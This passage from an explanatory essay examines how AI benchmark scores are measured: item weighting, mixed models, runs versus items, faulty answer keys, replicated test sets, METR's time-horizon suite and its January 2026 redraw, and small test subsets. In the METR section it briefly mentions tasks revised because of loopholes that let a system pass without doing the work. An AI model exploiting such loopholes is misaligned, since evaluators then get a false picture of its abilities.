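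Xie and colleagues estimated a general ability for each model and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking in each subject, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was above 0.98 for many subjects in history, medicine and the social sciences, but 0.847 for abstract algebra and only 0.442 for college mathematics. The figure for college mathematics is low partly because the subject has few items and many of them are very hard. Even so, the weight given to mathematics clearly matters more than, for example, how weight is divided between sociology and psychology.

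Their statistical method still requires a choice of weights. It divides each subject's contribution by the number of items in that subject so that large subjects do not dominate, which again gives the 56 subjects equal weight.

### A statistical model of items and systems

The sizes of MMLU's subjects affect what a score means. In February 2026, Keller and colleagues at NIST examined how precisely evaluators can measure a score, using the results of 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual relative of MMLU).

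They recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a tool that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version of it says that the probability *p* of a correct answer depends on the system's ability *a* and the item's difficulty *d*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The method estimates each system's ability and treats the item difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. Because all 22 systems answered the same items, each system's results help show how hard the items are, which makes the estimates for the other systems more precise.

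In exchange, the evaluator has to make more assumptions. In the simple version, item difficulties must follow the assumed distribution, and an item that is hard for one system must be hard for the rest in the same way. A chemistry question that suits one company's model especially well breaks the second assumption unless the evaluator adds a term for it. NIST notes that evaluators can check some assumptions against the data. The data can't show whether the items are a fair draw from a wider population, because they contain only the items that someone chose.

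On GPQA Diamond the three methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths.

| Method | Interval for accuracy on the benchmark itself | Interval for accuracy on similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average of several runs per item | Valid and narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, if the assumptions hold |

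The standard error of the simple average overstates the uncertainty about performance on the benchmark itself, because its formula treats differences between items as random sampling variation even though the items are fixed.

The estimated difficulties can help in balancing a set. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, so they would score lower on a version of GPQA Diamond with more chemistry and less physics. Question writers' labels, such as "hard undergraduate level", were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so balancing the set by those labels would have controlled its difficulty much less than intended.

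### Whether to buy more items or more runs

The mixed model also separates variation in results between items from variation between runs of the same item. NIST uses this split to compare table problems, where extra items would help more, with logic problems, where extra runs would help more.

Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much of the variance in programming scores comes from differences between items and how much from differences between runs. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 15,840 answers. If *B* is the variance between items and *W* the average variance between runs, a score from *n* items with *R* runs each has variance (*B* + *W*/*R*)/*n*. Unlimited runs would remove *W*, which shrinks the variance by a factor of 1 + *W*/*B* compared with a single run. For the median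 model this factor was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval around its score by only 14%. The largest reduction for any of the 16 models was 23%.

Counting every run as a separate item, a common mistake, gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to show which model was better.

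New problems cost more than new runs, because someone has to write and check them. Suppose a new item costs *c* times as much as one run. The total cost is then proportional to *n*(*c* + *R*), and for a fixed budget the evaluator wants the smallest value of

(*B* + *W*/*R*) × (*c* + *R*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *R* to zero gives *R* = √(*cW*/*B*). For the median model, *W*/*B* is 0.34. If an item costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per item is therefore about six. For the same money, three runs per item give a variance only about 2% higher, but a single run gives one about 21% higher. If an item costs as much as ten runs, two runs per item are enough. Zhou and Wen conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to measure *W* and *B*, for which two or three runs suffice.

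This advice applies to the score of a single system. Wang found that repeated runs often matter more when comparing systems on the same items. Evaluators should therefore use a pilot to calculate the split for the score or difference they plan to report.

### Items that rise and fall together

In a set such as DROP, groups of related questions are visible because they share a passage. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for hidden groups in four older benchmarks. They compared pairs of items by which models passed and failed each one, using between 8 and 14 models of the time, including GPT-4. The patterns of passes and failures were more alike than expected by chance.

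The implications of this are less clear. For their chance comparison, they shuffled each model's results among the items. This removes any hidden groups of related items, but also the difference between easy items, which every model passes, and hard ones, which every model fails. Almost any benchmark with both easy and hard items would therefore give a significant result, even if its items were not related in any other way.

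For their best-known result, they drew 100,000 random sets of item weights and recalculated every model's score with each set. On three of the benchmarks a score could change by up to 10%, and on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. This procedure is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method of estimating sampling error. With 1,200 items and a score of 70%, sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 11 points between the lowest and highest of 100,000 draws. The result therefore shows that 1,200 items are too few to separate two nearly equal models, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark was unbalanced.

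They also weighted items by cluster, which moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking. The clusters were based on which items the models passed and failed, so the weights depended on the results they were meant to correct. Sinclair warned corpus builders about this circularity.

On ANLI, models tended to get similar results on items whose writers had noted similar reasons why a model might have failed. Similarity in wording did not predict similar results. For example, a model can fail two items about quite different things because it did not add up some numbers in either. Ailem and colleagues conclude that shared points of failure probably matter more than shared topics. A builder who spreads items evenly over topics may therefore still include far too many that depend on one skill. This is a reason to label items by what they demand, as Zhou and colleagues did with their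 18 scales.

### Finding faulty items from the pattern of results

In Xie and colleagues' MMLU data, 2,589 items (19.6%) gave no information about a model's ability in the subject. Models answered these items correctly only 17.1% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the rest. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so models evidently tended to choose particular answers that the key marks as wrong. Some of these questions may mislead nearly every model, and others may have an incorrect key.

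In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used correlations between items to search for faulty ones. If an average score is a fair summary of ability, a better system should have a better chance on every item, so results on any two items should be positively correlated across systems. An item that correlates weakly or negatively with the others is suspect. They applied this method to nine benchmarks, with 40 to 91 models on each, and gave the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark to reviewers, including doctors for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had real faults.

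Some faults arose in preparing the questions and others in scoring the answers. Some college chemistry questions in MMLU lost their correct answer when someone cut the options from five to four. In the Thai exam, software that converted images to text misread the numeral seven as three. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the scoring program accepted "$7" as the answer to one question but rejected "$7.00".

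Scoring faults are easy to miss because the question and its answer are both fine. Truong and colleagues had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, then checked its work. They found faults in about 30, and in 28 of those the fault was in the scoring. These faults come from one scoring program, so the same questions might work well with another.

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Hu, Liang and colleagues used fewer models and more runs. They ranked six models by strength, ran each 20 times on every item, and flagged items on which stronger models did significantly worse than weaker ones. Depending on which six models they used, they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA, 27% to 32% of MMLU, 4% to 28% of GSM8K, and 4% to 8% of MATH, a set of competition problems.

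These are items to review, and nobody has confirmed that half of GPQA is faulty. The test allows up to 5% false alarms among sound items, which could account for the lowest figures. The high figure for GPQA may reflect the models more than the questions, since the largest model in the main series had 32 billion parameters. A weak model that can't answer a graduate question but always picks the third option will be right 20 times out of 20 when that option is correct, and will appear to beat a stronger model that reasons and fails. The wide range for GSM8K also suggests caution. Truong and colleagues found that their method became more accurate with more varied models, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

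Deleting flagged items without reading them could unbalance a set. An item may correlate poorly with the rest because it is broken, or because it is the only one that tests a particular skill. When Xie and colleagues placed all of MMLU on a single scale of ability, 30.0% of items appeared uninformative, but the share fell to 19.6% when each subject had its own scale. Many items that look useless in a test of general ability are therefore informative about something narrower, and removing them would leave a set that is very consistent internally but covers fewer skills.

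### Why more items do not cure a fixed share of faults

Wrong answer keys cause errors that adding items does not reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the scoring method also causes such errors, because averaging over items does not remove its effect.

Let *f* be the share of faulty items, *p* a system's accuracy on sound items, and *g* its pass rate on faulty ones. Its expected score is

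(1 − *f*)*p* + *fg*

The number of items does not appear in this formula. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that is always right scores 95% whether the set has 200 items or 200,000.

Faulty items often lower some systems' scores more than others', which matters more than a uniform loss of five points would. Suppose system A passes 97% of sound items and system B passes 95%. On the faulty 5%, A always gives the true answer and is marked wrong, while B gives the answer in the faulty key half the time, perhaps because it saw the questions during training. The expected scores are then 92.2% for A and 92.8% for B. On a small set, noise would hide this gap. With enough items from the same process, the gap becomes statistically significant, and the evaluator confidently concludes that the worse system is better.

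Faulty questions distort rankings most near the top of the scale, where they can outnumber real failures. Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the questions were revised and second afterwards. The best score on GPQA Diamond in September 2026, 95.45%, corresponds to about nine failures in 198 questions. If even four or five of those questions have a wrong answer in the key, the remaining differences between leading models mostly reflect those errors.

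At that point, checking items is a better use of money than adding them. A random check of 200 items would estimate a 5% fault rate to within about three percentage points, and the evaluator could then say how far the scores can be trusted. But random checking is a slow way to find faults. In an earlier revision of GSM8K, 88 of 997 questions were marked invalid, so a random 50 would contain only four or five of them. Checking the most suspicious items first finds far more faults per hour, but the evaluator can't use the share of faults among them to estimate the share in the whole set.

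## What happened when test sets were redrawn

Checking answer keys shows which items in a set are faulty, but not how systems would have scored on other items of the same kind. Finding that out requires collecting a second set and running the same systems on both.

### A second ImageNet

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original builders' procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet's best-known test is narrow, since the system only has to say which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph shows. Researchers had compared models on the same photographs for years, so later models might have scored well because of choices that happened to suit those photographs.

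Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Later models kept their lead and even widened it slightly, whereas they should have lost it if they had merely adapted to the old photographs.

The change in accuracy depended on how the team selected photographs. Crowd workers judged whether each candidate photograph showed the named object, and the team recorded the share who said it did. The team then built three new test sets, each with a different rule about that share. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on the set meant to match it and about two points higher on the set with the clearest photographs.

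Even the matched set was probably harder than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that when only a few workers judge each photograph, the share who agree is partly luck. The new candidates were less clear on average than the original photographs, so a high share among them was more often due to luck. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

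### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has redrawn part of a more varied set. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It reports each system's result as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon should pass about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only a fraction of that time itself.

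Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR built the suite from three sets of tasks because no existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. One set consists of 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench has a handful of research tasks on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST supplies most of the tasks in between and many of the long ones.

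To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no reliable times, someone estimates the length. It then fits a curve to each system's results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the system's 50% horizon, the system's chance of success *p* follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

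This closely resembles NIST's simple model, in which a system's ability minus an item's difficulty determines its chance of success. Here log *h* is the ability and log *t* is the difficulty. Unlike NIST's model, this one bases difficulty on people's working times rather than on the results of the systems under test, which avoids the circularity that Sinclair warned about. The slope *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

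The roughly 230 tasks in the current version belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 16 × 1/4 = 4. That total would be 16 if every task counted equally and 1 if every family did, so the rule is a compromise between the two averages that gave different MMLU scores. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

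The intervals come from a three-stage bootstrap. It draws families at random from the suite with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and attempts at each task, in the same way. It recalculates the weights, refits the curve and repeats the process many times. Because whole families enter or leave together, the intervals account for the similarity of tasks within a family.

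Repeating the same tasks would not narrow these intervals much. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, two thirds of the variance in its results would come from differences between tasks, and only adding tasks could reduce the uncertainty this causes.

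### The redraw of January 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had missed the first version and had since passed quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a system pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had timed only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

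METR measured 14 models again. The table gives the published before-and-after horizons in minutes, with intervals in brackets.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
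| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so horizons appeared to grow by a factor of about 6.9 a year instead of 4.6, although METR had tested no new models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but its calculation reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

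METR had also changed the software it uses to run the tests, which could have caused the shifts. To check, it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and the new software. The horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 116 and 119 for o3. Most of the change therefore came from the different tasks, along with chance in the runs.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and attributes this to updating the pool without "a rigid selection criteria". Recht and colleagues could repeat an existing procedure, although one step was imprecise, whereas METR chose tasks using general principles such as "self-contained" and "well-specified", which don't specify how many tasks of each kind and length to include.

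Most of the new estimates fall within the old intervals, but this is limited reassurance because the two versions share 155 tasks, and the intervals describe how much a result would vary with an entirely new set. For a simple average over unrelated tasks, that overlap would make the typical change less than half as large as it would be between two sets with no tasks in common. Even so, the later GPT-4's new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0.

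Readers paid more attention to the steeper trend than to the reason for it. The essay *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the update as a sign that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and drew conclusions about when general AI might arrive. Progress may well have sped up, but changing a third of the tasks had just moved the estimated growth since 2023 by half. A forecast that depends on the exact rate therefore needs a wide margin of error to account for the choice of tasks.

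### Why the longest tasks decide the result near the ceiling

To locate a system's 50% point, an evaluator needs tasks that the system usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. The suite had plenty of both when horizons were a few minutes or an hour. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warned that even the enlarged suite was already close to its ceiling.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit on its horizon. METR's staff urged caution on Twitter, where David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

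The shape of the fitted curve makes this clearer. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a slope *β* of about 0.6 and these pass rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 123 hours | 20% |

No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the lower part of the curve, where the model should mostly fail, is an extrapolation. The slope is also so shallow that a small error in a pass rate becomes a large error in hours. If a system passes about half of the 31 longest tasks, the margin of error on that pass rate is about 18 points either way, even if the tasks are unrelated. On this curve, a move from 50% to 68% corresponds to a horizon more than three times as long.

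Adding long tasks brings the upper limit closer to the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate with 14 long tasks and 2.3 times with 31. But 31 are not enough for a stronger model. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Very short tasks can affect the estimate too. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far below a system's horizon. A few careless failures on those tasks flatten the fitted curve, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR tested the effect in March 2026 by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

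METR then tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. METR tested the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that the suite has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

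In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the ceiling is partly a product of the 50% standard, because the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. This is correct, and 80% is closer to what most users would call reliable. But stricter standards also have a sampling problem. METR notes that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could decide the result.

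### Leaving out the public tasks

Removing items also shows how much a result depends on which ones were chosen. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, along with their solutions, so a model might have been trained on them. METR recalculated every horizon without these tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

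Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench, which has only five tasks. Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, succeeded in none of its attempts at one task, a quarter at two others and half at a fourth. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of these four tasks and in 86% of attempts at the other.

METR thinks Opus 4.6's high scores on the RE-Bench tasks are genuine and not the result of having seen the answers, for three reasons. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most RE-Bench tasks also involve making code or a model run better, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at this kind of work elsewhere. If the scores are genuine, the 12-hour figure is not wrong, but nearly five hours of it come from a handful of tasks that suit this model. A suite with another kind of eight-hour task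 would have produced a different figure.

After comparing these effects, METR concluded that the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than the choice of statistical method, often a factor of two in either direction. The published intervals already allow for that factor, but they assume that new tasks would resemble the existing ones, which the January redraw showed to be only roughly true.

### Errors in the human times

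The task lengths on the horizontal axis are also uncertain. METR used tasks that several people completed to estimate that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without a timing are within a factor of about four.

These errors do not cancel out, for the same reason that the second ImageNet was harder than planned. Many of the longest recorded times are too high by chance. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes 10, a system that passes it gets too much credit. The lengths of most of the longest tasks are estimates, so the problem is worst in the range where the leading models' horizons lie.

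METR tried two corrections. The first treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The second added extra random error to the task times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR warns against taking these figures literally because the extrapolation is very uncertain.

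Other errors have the opposite effect. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or failed and might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent re-analysis published in late November, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

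The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon is too long by the same factor, so the ratios between models' horizons, and therefore the doubling time, do not change. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. Suppose that tasks recorded as ten times longer than others really take eight times as long. The true growth in log *h* is then log 8/log 10, or about 90%, of the measured growth, and a measured doubling time of 131 days becomes 145.

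ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and the real trend would be steeper than it appears.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

A task that takes people longer is not necessarily harder for an AI system, even if the human times are measured perfectly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) examines this with results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. It uses item response theory, a family of methods that infer each item's difficulty from which systems pass it, and then fits a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to relate that difficulty to human time. METR's formula instead requires the relation to be a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

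For comparison, the analysis includes the line that would result if human time explained exactly half of the variation in difficulty. This line rises by 1/√2, or about 0.71, standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log time. On METR's tasks, human time strongly predicted difficulty overall, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

A system can cross a flat stretch like this with little improvement. Its horizon may jump from 3 minutes to 25 because it became slightly better at many tasks of similar difficulty, whereas the same eightfold increase further up the scale would require much more improvement. The flat stretch also makes horizons in that range sensitive to the exact tasks in the suite, since many different task lengths correspond to nearly the same difficulty. This may be part of why GPT-4's horizon, which is only a few minutes,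 changed so much in January.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. The method again produced usable horizons that ranked the models sensibly. The paper describes these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the choice of human times, the type of task and the mix of attempts. When METR looked at other fields, it found roughly exponential growth in each, but the horizons differed so much that a model with a 12-hour horizon in software may have one of minutes elsewhere.

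### Whether too few tasks carry the trend

Critics often say that the whole chart depends on a tiny sample, and their concern is sound. Only tasks of roughly the right length help much in locating a model's horizon, and there were few of these for the leading models. When METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the test "only covers 14 samples", but that number can only refer to part of the suite, which had 170 tasks at the time.

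Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says it is hard to identify anything of substance that METR's benchmark shows. One of his two main complaints is that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR replies that its contractors are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. It agrees that they are slower than people who already know the project, and says its two-hour tasks are better understood as two hours of work for a new employee. If their slowness makes every completion time too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long but the growth rate is unaffected.

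The figures from the January redraw are also strong evidence that the chart shows real progress. The measured horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of about 91. If GPT-4's true figure were twice as high and Opus 4.5's half as high, the factor would still be about 23, and the number of doublings in that period would fall from 6.5 to 4.5. Systems therefore clearly improved enormously on tasks of this type, even if the measurements are off by a factor of two, but errors of that size make it very uncertain how fast they improved and which of two neighbouring models is ahead.

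### Tasks that a program cannot score

Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic, a problem that drawing new tasks from the same sources could not address. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from ordinary work: a program must be able to score every task, none involves dealing with other people or systems, few require the system to economise on a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The 73 tasks added in January passed the same filters. Similarly, Recht and colleagues could not have discovered which countries' photographs were missing from ImageNet by collecting more from similar sources.

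In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. METR has its own evidence that this bias matters. Systems did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite, and in a later study their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Figures from companies' own projects, such as the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also suggest that the bias matters.

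METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

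The longer tasks raise the upper limit of the old measure, while the open-ended ones add work that the earlier rules excluded. In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the magazine that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

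A few tasks of this kind cannot establish how much weaker the models are at judgement in general. Designing evaluations and grading philosophy are two examples from a population of tasks that nobody has listed, and METR's researchers may be harder to please than most. But the results do show that the upward trend on automatically scored tasks should not be extended to all AI research work. A large sample of judgement tasks will also be harder to collect, because a relevant expert has to judge every answer.

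## Experiments with smaller test sets

Large tests take a lot of computing even when a program can score them. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) mentions one large model that needed 4,200 GPU hours to complete HELM, a suite of language-model benchmarks. Many researchers have therefore looked for small subsets that give nearly the same result as the full set. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject, which has grown quickly since 2024.

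These subsets only have to reproduce the result of the full set, so they inherit any gaps in what it covers.

### How much information an item carries

Many of the methods use item response theory. In its simplest form this is the model that NIST used, in which the chance of success depends on the system's ability *a* minus the item's difficulty *d*. The common version adds a discrimination *k* for each item:

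*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*k*(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

The larger *k* is, the more sharply the chance of a correct answer rises around the point where ability equals difficulty, so an item with high discrimination separates systems just below its difficulty from those just above it well.

An item's information measures how much its result helps estimate a system's ability, and equals *k*²*p*(1 − *p*). If a system is almost certain to pass an item, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, and a pass adds almost no information. The table gives the figures for items with a discrimination of 1.5.

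| Item's difficulty | Chance of passing | Information | Items needed to match one at the model's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the model's level | 50% | 0.563 | 1 |
| 1 unit easier | 82% | 0.336 | 1.7 |
| 2 units easier | 95% | 0.102 | 5.5 |
| 3 units easier | 99% | 0.024 | 23 |

Information adds up across items if their results are independent once ability is known. The variance of an unbiased estimate of ability can't be lower than 1 divided by the total information. Sixteen items at the model's level provide 9 units of information, so the standard error can be as low as a third of a unit on the ability scale. Matching that precision with items three units easier on the same scale would take about 370 items.

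The most informative items are those at the model's own level, and a model passes about half of these whatever its accuracy on the full set, so its pass rate on them is not a fair estimate of its benchmark score. The evaluator instead uses the model's results on these items to estimate its ability, calculates its chance of passing each item in the full set, and averages those chances to predict the score. This requires the difficulty and discrimination of every item, which usually come from the results of earlier models.

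### From 100 items to 50

The best-known early method, tinyBenchmarks (2024), chose 100 items to represent a full benchmark. According to *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025), it fits an item response model to earlier models' results, groups items with similar fitted characteristics, and keeps the item nearest the centre of each group. A later method, metabench, used results from about 5,000 models to choose items by how much information each provided. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that metabench's typical error in predicting full scores was 1.5 percentage points.

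Wang and colleagues claim a much larger cut, to as little as one item in 200. Their method, EssenceBench, uses data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of which models passed which items. The method first drops items that nearly duplicate another in wording or in which models pass them. It then generates random subsets of the remaining items. Over many rounds, it keeps the subsets that best predict the full scores, then combines and alters them to make new ones. A fitted curve converts a model's score on the final subset into a predicted full score.

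A tenth of the models, drawn at random from each of ten score bands, were held back for testing. The table shows the root mean square error, in percentage points, on three benchmarks.

| | GSM8K, 50 items | GSM8K, 500 | HellaSwag, 50 | HellaSwag, 500 | MMLU, 50 | MMLU, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| metabench | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
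| EssenceBench | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, has about 10,000 items, so one in 200 is 50 items. Random selection did almost as well as EssenceBench at that size because it also used a fitted curve. Without the curve, the average of 50 random items has a standard error of about 5.7 points for a model with 80% accuracy. Most of the improvement on HellaSwag therefore seems to come from the curve rather than the choice of items.

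According to the abstract, 95% of models stay within 5% of their true ranking position with 50 HellaSwag items. But in the detailed results, 74% of models were within 5%, and 95% were within 10%, which is 40 places on a leaderboard of 400 models.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also found that the prediction step matters. Replacing that step alone with kernel ridge regression, a standard technique for fitting smooth relationships, greatly improved existing methods. Choosing questions that are informative about the full score and overlap little with each other reduced the error further. Together, the two changes consistently beat the earlier methods, except when there was very little data to fit.

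*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) uses no earlier results from models. It selects items by the meaning of their text, so that each item in the full collection has a close neighbour in the subset. On 35 benchmarks with more than 61,000 items and 18 leading models, this preserved scores better than twelve other methods, some of which did use models' scores. The subset can't be overfitted to old models, but similar text is an imperfect guide to what an item requires. On ANLI, for example, Ailem and colleagues found that similarity of text did not predict similar results.

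### Models stronger than those used for fitting

EssenceBench's test models were new to the method but came from the same range of ability as the models used to build it. Developers usually want to test a model that is better than its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods in both situations, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. Each method used the full results of some models to predict the scores of others from 50 items. They first split the models at random, then fitted the methods on the weakest half and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

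| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random subset | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random subset with a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with a regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random subset with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, a regression on a random subset beat most of the methods that select items carefully. For stronger models, its error was about three times that of the plain average, and none of the earlier methods consistently beat that average.

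The regression fails because it learns from the old models which patterns of passes go with which scores on the full test set. If none of those models scored above 60%, the data contain no example of an 85% score, and the prediction for a model that scores 85% tends to fall back towards the old range.

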